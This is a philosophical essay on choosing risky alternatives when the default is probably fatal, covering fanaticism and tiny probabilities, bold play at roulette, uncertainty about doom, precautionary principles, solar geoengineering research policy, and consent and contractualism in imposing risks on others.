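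In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes a different case against caution in moral decisions. Each decision belongs to a longer series, and all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to follow a policy of maximizing expected value throughout the series. For instance, a hospital might offer 1,000 patients an operation that has a 5 in 100 chance of saving each patient but imposes a loss on each equivalent to 0.02 of a life. It would save about 50 lives, for a total loss equivalent to 20. The chance that it saves fewer than 20 is far below 1 in 10,000, so even a very cautious hospital should approve the operation. But a patient who thought only of himself would refuse it if his *r*(*p*) were *p*².

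This argument works well for hospitals and charities, which make many similar decisions, but less well for someone facing a fatal default. A dying man may have only one gamble left, and a species that dies out can't make up for its loss later. Zhao can reply that the series could include all the moral decisions a person makes, but if one of them matters more than all the others combined, the others won't offset its outcome.

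The objection from the waiting list seems stronger to me than it would if the theory's advice were attractive in the individual case.

A patient may reasonably hate the thought of spending his last month in pain for a 5 in 100 chance of living. But he can allow for that by giving the pain a higher *c*, and he will then get the same answer today as when the organ arrives.

### Whether the bar can fall without limit

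For a single patient, the bar is at least *d* + *c*, so it cannot fall below *c*. But *c* is a share of the value of survival, so it shrinks as more depends on surviving. Suppose a programme to prevent human extinction does as much harm as the loss of 1,000 lives. Then *c* is about 1 in 8 million if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 1 in 10 trillion if we also count 10 million billion people who might live in the future. On the second count, a programme that raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 10 trillion would be worth the loss of 1,000 lives. Many people think something has gone wrong by this point, even if they agreed with each step.

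Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to say how small a chance is worth taking. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems worth making, but the person dies the night after accepting 50,000 of them, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

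There are three ways out, none of them comfortable:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. However good a certain prize is and however small a chance may be, some larger prize makes the chance better.
- A *timid* theory rejects one of the exchanges. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory accepts that each ticket is better than the one before and denies that the last is better than the first.

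Expected utility is reckless if utility has no upper limit. If utility is proportional to years of life, each exchange multiplies expected utility by 9.99. Risk aversion doesn't help much. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², each exchange still multiplies the risk-weighted value by 9.98, so the person ends up with the last ticket. Risk-weighted utility can raise the smallest chance worth taking for a given prize, but a large enough prize always lowers it again.

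An upper limit on utility stops the exchanges. If no life, however long, is more than 100 times as good as one more year, nobody should give up a certain year for less than a 1 in 100 chance of anything. Such a limit is fairly plausible for one person's lifespan, though Beckstead and Thomas doubt it. It is much less plausible for the number of lives saved, because life matters as much to the millionth person saved as to the first.

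They support the point with a raffle example. A timid person may have to say that a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. But in the example, a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win activates a machine that saves 1,000 people. A modified machine saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves 999, which is surely an improvement. A further modification saves 100,000 people when it works and 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves nobody when it fails, and the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. A timid person has to reject one of those improvements, although each saves ten times as many people 99 times in 100 and loses only one more life otherwise.

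An upper limit also makes the value of saving people depend on things that have nothing to do with them. If enough good has already happened in distant galaxies, the total may be close to the limit, and relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people on Earth would then add almost nothing.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion, which it calls fanaticism, and defends it without assuming that people should maximise expected value. It argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs and let decisions depend on remote events that they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* (Harris) illustrates what accepting fanaticism could mean for a donor with £1,500. Spending the money on mosquito nets would probably save a life. Giving it to a project to simulate brains in computers,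 so that valuable life could continue indefinitely, could have a higher expected value, even though the project is probably physically impossible.

Wilkinson's arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept, but so does accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward. Someone who followed such a theory consistently would always have to choose the option most likely to lead to an infinite reward, however unlikely they thought one was. That is as hard to accept as the dependence on ancient Egypt.

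### Ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize, because maximising expected utility can make them very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same idea in a letter of 1714.

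A person who ignores very unlikely outcomes has to decide what counts as a single outcome. Ten years of happy life could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each very unlikely, so he could end up ignoring all ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix, though they do not endorse it. He could instead set aside the best and worst extremes of each option and use them only to break ties.

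That repair would still cause trouble for someone with a very bad default. Suppose he uses chances below 1 in 10,000 only to break ties. One treatment gives him a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival, and another gives him a 9 in 100,000 chance. He will choose the second if the two are otherwise equal, but he won't walk to a different hospital to get it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that ignoring unlikely possibilities altogether leaves people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

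Small chances also add up. The chance that a seat belt will save a driver's life on a particular journey is tiny, so a driver who ignored tiny chances would never wear one. Over a lifetime of driving, the chance is no longer tiny. A defender of the proposal could tell the driver to consider all his journeys together, but would then have to explain which decisions should be grouped this way. If all of them should, very few chances will be small enough to ignore.

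### Which real decisions come close

Most decisions about a probably fatal default are far from these extremes. A doctor who treats a few hundred patients with a 1 in 100 chance of cure can expect to see at least one cured, and the rabies protocol may have had about a 5 in 100 chance of working. If odds like these were negligible, a surgeon could also ignore a 1 in 100 risk of killing a healthy patient. And because no treatment offers 10^50,000 years of life, a patient can accept a long shot without also having to accept the devil's last ticket.

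Decisions about extinction come closer to depending on tiny chances because so much more is at stake, but many of them still don't. If a programme would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 6%, it is worth a great deal even if we count only the people alive today. The chance looks tiny only when we divide it among the people who contribute. If 100,000 donors pay for the programme, each is responsible on average for an improvement of 1 in 10 million. If they all ignored chances below 1 in a million, none of them would donate and humanity would lose the whole percentage point. They should judge the programme by its total effect, then decide how to share the cost.

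The problem is real when the whole programme has only a tiny chance of success and an enormous prize has to make up for it. Harris's brain simulations are an example. So is a stranger who asks for somebody's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the owner refuses, the stranger can easily promise a thousand times more without giving any new evidence that he will pay.

Nobody can estimate the probability in these cases, also. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. That is a small yearly chance, but scientists can check it against craters and counts of asteroids. Nobody can similarly check whether the stranger's chance of keeping his promise is 1 in a trillion or 1 in a trillion trillion, and the decision to hand over the wallet may depend on the answer. A person can distrust a calculation like that without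 deciding that small chances never count. He has much less reason to distrust one that depends on whether a treatment's chance of success is 1 in 100 or 5 in 100, since researchers can find out with a trial.

### When a bigger gamble is the better one

People with a bad default sometimes have to choose how to gamble as well as whether to gamble. For example, a man might have $20 and need $100 by tonight, and any smaller sum would be useless to him. His only way to get the money is to bet on red at an American roulette wheel. A winning bet pays an amount equal to the stake, and red comes up 18 times in 38.

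One strategy is *bold play*. He bets everything he has, or just enough to reach $100 if that is less. Let *p* be his chance of winning a bet, 18/38, and *q* his chance of losing it, 20/38. Let *f*(20) be his chance of reaching the goal when he has $20, and so on. From $20 he goes to $40 or to nothing, and from $40 to $80 or to nothing. At $80 he needs to bet only $20, so he either reaches $100 or falls to $60. At $60 he bets $40, and either reaches $100 or is back at $20. Therefore

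*f*(20) = *p* × *f*(40)
*f*(40) = *p* × *f*(80)
*f*(80) = *p* + *q* × *f*(60)
*f*(60) = *p* + *q* × *f*(20)

Substituting each line into the one above gives

*f*(20) = *p*³(1 + *q*) / (1 − *p*²*q*²) = 0.173

He has about a 17% chance of success.

A more cautious man might bet $1 at a time. If he has *k* dollars, his next bet takes him to *k* + 1 or *k* − 1, so

*f*(*k*) = *p* × *f*(*k* + 1) + *q* × *f*(*k* − 1)

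Since *p* and *q* add up to 1, we can rearrange this as

*f*(*k* + 1) − *f*(*k*) = (*q*/*p*) × [*f*(*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1)]

Each extra dollar therefore adds *q*/*p*, or 10/9, times as much to his chance as the dollar before it. His chance with $20 is the sum of the first 20 of these steps. All 100 steps add up to 1, because a man with $100 has already succeeded. Adding up the two geometric series gives

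*f*(20) = [(10/9)^20 − 1] / [(10/9)^100 − 1] = 7.2 / 37,600 = 0.0002

His chance is about 0.02%, roughly 900 times smaller than with bold play.

The cautious man does so badly because he bets so much more money in total. The casino keeps an average of about 5 cents of every dollar bet. The bold player bets about $51 in total on average, and so loses an average of $2.70 of his $20. The man who bets $1 at a time bets about $380 on average, and so loses nearly all of his $20. Even in a fair game, no strategy could give either man more than a 20% chance of turning $20 into $100, so bold play gets most of what is possible. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target than bold play in unfavourable games of this kind.

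If the odds favour the player, caution is far better. With a 20 in 38 chance of winning each bet, the man who bets $1 at a time has about an 88% chance of reaching $100, while the bold player has only about 23%. People with a bad default therefore need to know whether more time improves their chances before they copy the bold player. They should keep working carefully if each month of work makes success more likely, but one large attempt may be their best hope if they are using up resources faster than they produce results.

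Even a very cautious person, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² or something steeper, should bet boldly. Only two outcomes matter to the man, reaching $100 and failing to, and anyone who prefers the first should want the strategy that makes it more likely.

This is true only if every outcome short of the goal is equally bad. If $20 is worth a fifth as much to the man as $100, he should keep his money, because his chance of reaching $100 is only 0.173, which is less than a fifth. If he can borrow money to bet with, he may end up in debt, which is worse than the default. The money also has to be his own, since other people may have uses for it that don't depend on reaching $100.

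Patients seldom meet these conditions exactly. Silvestri and colleagues mention that some people with a terminal illness want above all to reach a particular event, such as a child's wedding. Imagine a woman with four months to live whose daughter will marry in eight. One treatment would give her exactly three more months. Another has a 1 in 5 chance of giving her twelve more months and otherwise does nothing. If she cares only about the wedding, she should choose the second, because the first would certainly leave her a month short. If she values every month equally, she should choose the first, because the second adds only 2.4 months on average. Most people in her position would care about both, and would have to decide how many ordinary months to give up for a 1 in 5 chance of being at the wedding.

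## How sure one must be that the default is fatal

The woman who was told she has four months to live is relying on a prognosis, and doctors sometimes get those wrong. If she has two years, she will live to see the wedding without treatment, and taking a dangerous drug might be the only thing that prevents it. So far we have treated *d* as a known number, but people often have to choose while they are still unsure whether the default is fatal.

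Suppose a scan shows that a man has one of two diseases that look alike. Without treatment, he has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the year if he has the first and a 99 in 100 chance if he has the second. Let *w* now stand for his *credence* that he has the fatal disease, which is how strongly he believes it on a scale from 0 to 1. His overall chance of survival under the default is then

*d* = 0.01*w* + 0.99(1 − *w*)

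| Credence that the disease is fatal (*w*) | Overall *d* | Bar, with *c* at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A little doubt makes a large proportional difference to the chance of survival. A man who is 99% sure that he has the fatal disease has twice the chance of a man who is certain, and a man who is 90% sure has about eleven times the chance. This matters most when the treatment is unlikely to work. A treatment with an overall success rate of 3 in 100 is just good enough for the man who is certain, but not for the other two. One with a rate of 30 in 100 is easily good enough for all three, so none of them needs proof that he is dying before he accepts it.

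### When the alternative endangers people who were safe

The alternative's success rate must be averaged over both diseases too. Suppose an operation gives the man a 0.30 chance of survival if his disease is fatal and a 0.90 chance if it is mild. With the mild disease, surgery is far more dangerous than doing nothing. If *w* is 0.5, his overall chance of survival is 0.60 with surgery and 0.50 without it. If he took the 0.30 from a study of patients with the fatal disease and compared it with his 0.50, he would wrongly refuse the operation.

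Ignoring cost, the operation is the better choice when

0.30*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*) > 0.01*w* + 0.99(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to 0.38*w* > 0.09, so *w* must be above about 0.24. Surgery adds 0.29 to his chance of survival if the disease is fatal and subtracts 0.09 if it is mild. The credence he needs is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 0.09/0.38. So he can be right to have the operation even if he thinks the disease is probably mild.

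The answer depends heavily on how much harm surgery does to someone who didn't need it.

| Chance of surviving surgery if the disease is mild | Credence needed that it is fatal |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Any above 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the top row, surgery is harmless to a man with the mild disease, so he should have it even if he only slightly suspects the fatal one. In the bottom row, surgery is equally dangerous with either disease, so he should be fairly confident that he has the fatal one before he has surgery. Similarly, a government can pay for a telescope to look for asteroids even if it only faintly suspects an impact, but it should be much surer before it evacuates a country.

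### Mistakes in the argument for doom

A credence that the default is fatal usually comes from an argument or a model, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the overall probability is

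P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

They are mainly concerned with arguments that a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

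Ord and his co-authors add that doubt lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason. Suppose an argument implies that humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving some threat. If there is a 5 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and humanity would then have a 70 in 100 chance, its overall chance is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.036

A plan that offers a 3 in 100 chance of survival whether or not the argument is sound looks 30 times better than the default to someone who trusts the argument completely. If we allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken, that plan is slightly worse than the default, but one that offers a 30 in 100 chance is still far better.

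It is hard to say how often such arguments are flawed, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 in 100 drug doses wrong. Long arguments are especially vulnerable because errors can occur at any step. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26 in 100.

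But a flaw in an argument for doom doesn't make the default safe. Correcting a flawed argument may barely change its conclusion, as happened with the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had argued that the collider could not destroy the Earth, partly because natural collisions had not already done so. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence was weaker than it looked, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. When they corrected the argument, they still found the risk to be below one in a trillion a year. Likewise, someone who finds a mistake in an argument for doom should ask what the danger would be without that argument, rather than assume it is zero.

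Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments and setting up a "red team" to attack the experts' conclusions. If two arguments each have a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 400. Two arguments that share a doubtful premise give much less reassurance, because if the premise is false, it undermines both.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses warnings of disaster from AI, argues against ignoring a warning until somebody supplies reliable probabilities, because risk managers nearly always have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and the lack of good numbers was no reason to favour launching.

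### What it is worth to find out first

A test that identified the man's disease would let him have the operation only if he needed it. The value of the test depends on how likely it is to change his decision. With *w* at 0.5, he would have surgery without the test, so it helps him only if the disease turns out to be mild. In that case it raises his chance of survival by 0.09, so the average gain is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. With *w* at 0.05, he would refuse surgery without the test, so it helps him only if the disease turns out to be fatal. It then raises his chance of survival by 0.29, so the average gain is 0.05 × 0.29, or about 0.015.

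| *w* | What he would do without the test | Value of a test that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Refuse surgery | 0.015 |
| 0.24 | Either | 0.069 |
| 0.50 | Have surgery | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | Have surgery | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | Have surgery | 0.001 |

Two people can therefore disagree about waiting for more evidence even if they agree about the operation, the test and the value of each outcome. A man who is 99% sure he is dying should wait for the test only if he loses almost nothing by the delay, while someone who is about 24% sure should be willing to lose a good deal.

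An imperfect test is worth much less. Suppose the man starts at 0.5 and the test is right 80% of the time for either disease. If it indicates the mild disease, his credence in the fatal one falls to 0.2, which is just low enough for him to refuse surgery. The test raises his overall chance of survival only from 0.60 to 0.607. If the test is right 70% of the time, the same result lowers his credence only to 0.3, so he should have surgery whatever the test shows, and the test is of no use for this decision.

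### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes nobody can say whether *w* is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. Economists call it *Knightian uncertainty* when people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. "We simply do not know" also describes *bounded uncertainty*, where people know only that a probability lies within some band, which may be enough to decide. If the man is sure that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.9, the whole band is above 0.24 and he should have the operation. A band from 0.1 to 0.5 doesn't settle the matter, because 0.24 falls inside it.

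The *maximin* rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option with the best worst case. It is too cautious to apply everywhere. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5, depending on what happens. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second is 99% likely to be worth 15.

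The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He drew on conditions suggested by John Rawls, and proposed using the rule only when

1. people can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or know them very insecurely;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
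4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A family that insures its house gives up a sum it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it couldn't bear. The fourth condition keeps people from reorganising their lives around fantasies. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

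These conditions describe someone who has a safe option. The man with the uncertain diagnosis has none, because he could die with or without the operation. Both options have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally, whether the operation would save one patient in a thousand or 999. If the operation is painful, maximin wrongly favors refusing it, however likely it is to save him, because dying after a painful operation is slightly worse than dying without one. Gardiner's second condition rules out using maximin here, because the man cares a great deal about doing better than death, and maximin guarantees him nothing better.

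In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) gives an example in which the rule does determine the choice. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die anyway. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

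| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Hansson accepts this and considers it the precautionary choice. The rival rule of *minimax regret* compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice for the same situation. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding iron acetate, while adding it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treating the lake. Probabilities would leave less to argue about. Treatment gains 7 if the first group is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it is worth trying if that group has more than a 5 in 12 chance of being right.

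One could supply the missing probabilities by treating every possibility as equally likely, but the result can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greg Bognar has argued that people who assign probabilities this way and then maximise expected utility will make the same choices as Gardiner's principle recommends, which would make the principle redundant. If the man counts two diseases, *w* is 0.5 and he should have the operation. If he then learns that the mild disease has four subtypes and counts each separately, *w* falls to 0.2 and he should refuse it, even though he has learned nothing about how likely he is to die.

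One compromise is to give the worst cases extra weight without ignoring the others, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) explains how to justify this. The risk function *r*(*p*) from the previous section does something similar, but it requires probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* argues against looking for a single rule, and claims that several practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle.

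### The charge that precaution forbids everything

Maximin is one way to interpret the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious dangers before science has confirmed them. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That fits the calculations above, in which a man needed only a 0.24 credence that he was dying.

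The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to a stronger version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Nearly everything carries some risk of this kind, including regulation. A ban on nuclear power, for example, can lead to more deaths from coal. The stronger version therefore forbids both acting and not acting, and gives no guidance.

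The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. One is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, so a minor risk from regulating does not trigger them. The other is that past cases suggest the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Ignoring early warnings about asbestos, for example, was far riskier than acting on them.

These replies work when one option is much safer than the other. They don't help when both options could be disastrous, as in the dispute over superintelligence or the case of the man who may die with or without surgery. He has to ask how likely each disaster is, and he can't settle that question with a principle meant for people who can't answer it. Martin Peterson has argued that precautionary principles conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Critics answered that his proof assumed too much knowledge of the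 outcomes and their likelihoods, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends it to cases where people know much less.

### Solar geoengineering as a lesser evil

Solar geoengineering raises all these difficulties at once. The most widely studied method is to spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C for a few years. The particles don't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep growing more acidic. They also fall out within a year or two. If people stopped replacing them after decades of rising emissions, the warming they had been offsetting would quickly follow.

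The default here is severe damage from climate change, not certain death for everyone, and how severe it will be depends on what people do about emissions. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued for research into geoengineering because he doubted they would do enough. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the case as follows:

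1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on it.
3. There is little reason to expect that to change soon.
4. Unless it does, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably at least fifty years from now.
5. Both are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So if people have to choose, they should choose geoengineering.
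8. But they won't be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research soon.
9. So scientists should start soon.

Premise 6 compares the alternative with the default, as the patient does with *a* and *d*. Gardiner has doubts about the step from premise 6 to premise 7. Some people refuse to do certain things even to prevent something worse, and geoengineering might harm innocent people whom climate change would have spared. But he objects mainly to how the argument gets from a future emergency to research today.

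He objects first that the emergency may be avoidable. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull him out without asking how he got there, but someone who only expects that a child may fall in one day can build a wall. In the same way, governments could prevent the choice in premise 4 from arising by paying for a huge programme to make clean energy very cheap. They could also prepare for it in other ways, for example by storing solar panels or setting up a programme for climate refugees. So even if premises 1 to 8 are true, they don't show that geoengineering research is the best way to help.

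A defender can answer that governments have had decades to do these better things and haven't. Gardiner asks why someone so pessimistic about politics should expect governments to manage a careful research programme. That is a good question, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a government that won't rebuild its energy system may still pay for some research, which is much cheaper.

Preparing for the emergency might also make it more likely, because politicians who think they can cool the planet later may cut emissions less now. Gardiner adds that large research programmes create institutions with an interest in keeping the project going.

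A short calculation shows how strong these effects would have to be. Let *e* be the chance of the emergency without research and *f* the chance with it. If the emergency comes, suppose that geoengineering would prevent a share *g* of the loss, after subtracting any harm it does. The expected loss is then *e* without research and *f*(1 − *g*) with it, both as shares of the full loss. Leaving aside the price of the research, it is worth doing if

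*f* < *e*/(1 − *g*)

Suppose that *e* is 0.30. If geoengineering would prevent 40% of the loss, research is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of an emergency above 0.50. If geoengineering would prevent only 10%, raising the chance to 0.34 is enough to make research a mistake. People who expect geoengineering to work badly therefore have two reasons to oppose research, since it would achieve less and they should tolerate less political damage from it. But research might reduce the chance of an emergency if its results frightened governments into cutting emissions. Some scientists support research because they expect it to show that no proposal is good.

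Gardiner also offers a parody, in which climate change might cause chaos that forces families to fight to survive. Fighting would be better than starving, but only for families that had prepared, so parents should take their children out of school now and train them for combat. Gardiner thinks parents who did this would be evading their responsibility to prevent the chaos. The parody is less damaging than it looks, because the training would take up the children's whole lives, while geoengineering research uses only a small amount of money. According to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science and technology office (POST), the world spent about $340 million on geoengineering research from 2007 to 2025. That is about $18 million a year, too little to divert much money from other climate policies. The research could still affect politicians'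 willingness to cut emissions much more than its budget suggests.

Gardiner's last major objection is about responsibility. The people who fail to cut emissions will mostly not be the ones who have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe. He argues that a generation that forces this choice on its descendants owes them more than research, and may owe them compensation too. This gives people today a reason to do more for their descendants, but no reason to leave out the research.

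### Deaths with and without geoengineering

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, tested part of premise 6. They used two climate models to simulate an idealised scheme that cools the world by 1 °C in 2080, from 2.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. They combined the simulated temperatures with statistical estimates of how heat and cold affect death rates to compare deaths with and without the scheme.

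Harding and colleagues estimate that geoengineering would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. Deaths would fall in hotter, poorer regions and rise in cooler, richer ones. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval running from 1.2 million additional deaths a year to 2.7 million fewer. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, geoengineering has something like a 60 to 75% chance of reducing deaths from heat and cold. That falls far short of the guarantee standard, but it would be enough to choose geoengineering if nothing else were at stake.

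In Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, Anthony Harding calls it a first step and says that the potential to save lives outweighs the direct risks "for the risks we considered". A real programme would carry other risks, since it could stop suddenly, provoke a war or cool some regions too much. The study also compares two worlds with the same greenhouse gases, so it can't show whether the prospect of geoengineering would lead people to emit more. It supports premise 6 for a well-run scheme but doesn't answer Gardiner's main objections.

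David Keith, one of Harding's co-authors, draws a stronger conclusion. At a panel in New York in September 2026, he said that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers" and the harms of a small scheme balanced between the hemispheres appear small compared with its benefits. He acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) also reports his view that the world needs trusted assessment of existing science much more than new science.

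The UN Environment Programme is much less confident. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports its latest assessment, which is that current evidence does not support geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. The programme cites major gaps in knowledge and the lack of a global system of governance. Part of this disagreement is about science. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) mentions that estimates of some basic aerosol physics differ by a factor of two. But Keith is judging a modest, carefully balanced scheme, while the UN programme is asking whether anyone could run one in the world as it is, so both could be right.

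### Research policy in 2026

Most governments that have taken a position distinguish between researching geoengineering and using it. The British government opposes deployment but funds research, including five small outdoor experiments through its agency ARIA. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment and full application of the precautionary principle. In May, a working paper from the UN Environment Programme recommended more research, despite the programme's doubts.

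Some campaigners want to stop the research as well. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, argues that research makes the technology seem normal and encourages its development. She supports an international agreement never to use it, an idea that has gained ground among African ministers and small Pacific island states. She also argues that nobody can test the effects properly without deploying the technology on a large scale for a long time. If she is right, small experiments are like the test that was right only 70% of the time. Scientists might learn a lot about particles from them, but not enough to change anyone's decision about deployment.

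This is a serious objection to research whose only purpose is to show that geoengineering is safe. It applies less to research that could rule it out. A small experiment can't prove that a global scheme would protect the monsoon, for instance, but it could show that the particles clump together and fall too soon to be useful. Modellers can also study some large effects from past volcanic eruptions.

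Private companies complicate the choice between research and restraint. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million. Another company, Make Sunsets, has released 213 balloons and sells "cooling credits", though the amounts released are too small to affect the climate measurably. Mexico responded to its launches by banning deployment, but POST found no dedicated, binding international framework even for research. A government that does no research may therefore have to deal with someone else's scheme while knowing little about its effects.

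The European Union has launched a €35 million tender for work on detecting geoengineering schemes, identifying who is responsible and assessing their effects on the climate. Supporters and opponents both have reason to want this, because a ban is hard to enforce if nobody can detect violations, and governments that allowed a scheme would need to know whether it was working.

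## Taking the gamble on behalf of other people

A patient who accepts an operation with a 30 in 100 chance of success is risking his own life, but a company that sprays particles into the stratosphere is risking everyone's lives, including those of people who have never heard of it. An uncertain alternative that clears the bar is worth choosing for oneself, but that doesn't mean one may choose it for others.

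### What consent does

Suppose the patient refuses the operation, and the surgeon is certain that the refusal is a mistake. The surgeon may know *a* and *d* better than the patient, but *c* and *h* depend on how the patient values pain, time and life with a disability. The lung cancer patients studied by Silvestri and colleagues disagreed so widely about chemotherapy that a doctor who didn't ask them could easily have got their wishes wrong.

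Consent would also matter even if we already knew what people wanted. Most people think a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult even if he knows the patient's values perfectly, because the life at risk is the patient's. For the same reason, a patient may accept odds that nobody may impose on a stranger.

Individual consent works for operations because one patient can refuse without affecting the next, but a geoengineering scheme covers everyone or no one. If each person had a veto, a single refusal would leave everybody else with the default, which nobody consented to either. Requiring unanimous consent therefore has the same fault as requiring a guarantee, since both protect the default however bad it is.

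Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would also make ordinary life impossible. A driver's brakes may fail, for example, and he has not asked every pedestrian on his route for permission. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that strict principles against endangering others are workable only in a few odd cases. If people applied them to everyday conduct, they could do nothing at all.

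### Better for each person beforehand

Someone who can't get everyone's consent to a risk might still be able to justify it to each of them. *Contractualism*, a moral theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, makes this the test of whether an action is right. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints without adding them up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

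Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies the theory to risk and measures each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. One of his examples, which Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, involves a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine fails.

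Suppose life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health. The first vaccine is then worth 0.8 to a child and the second 0.999. If there were only one child, anyone who cared about her would choose the second. The same reasoning applies to each of the million children, so doctors who choose the second vaccine can truthfully tell every family, including the families of the roughly 1,000 children who will die, that they did what was best for that child.

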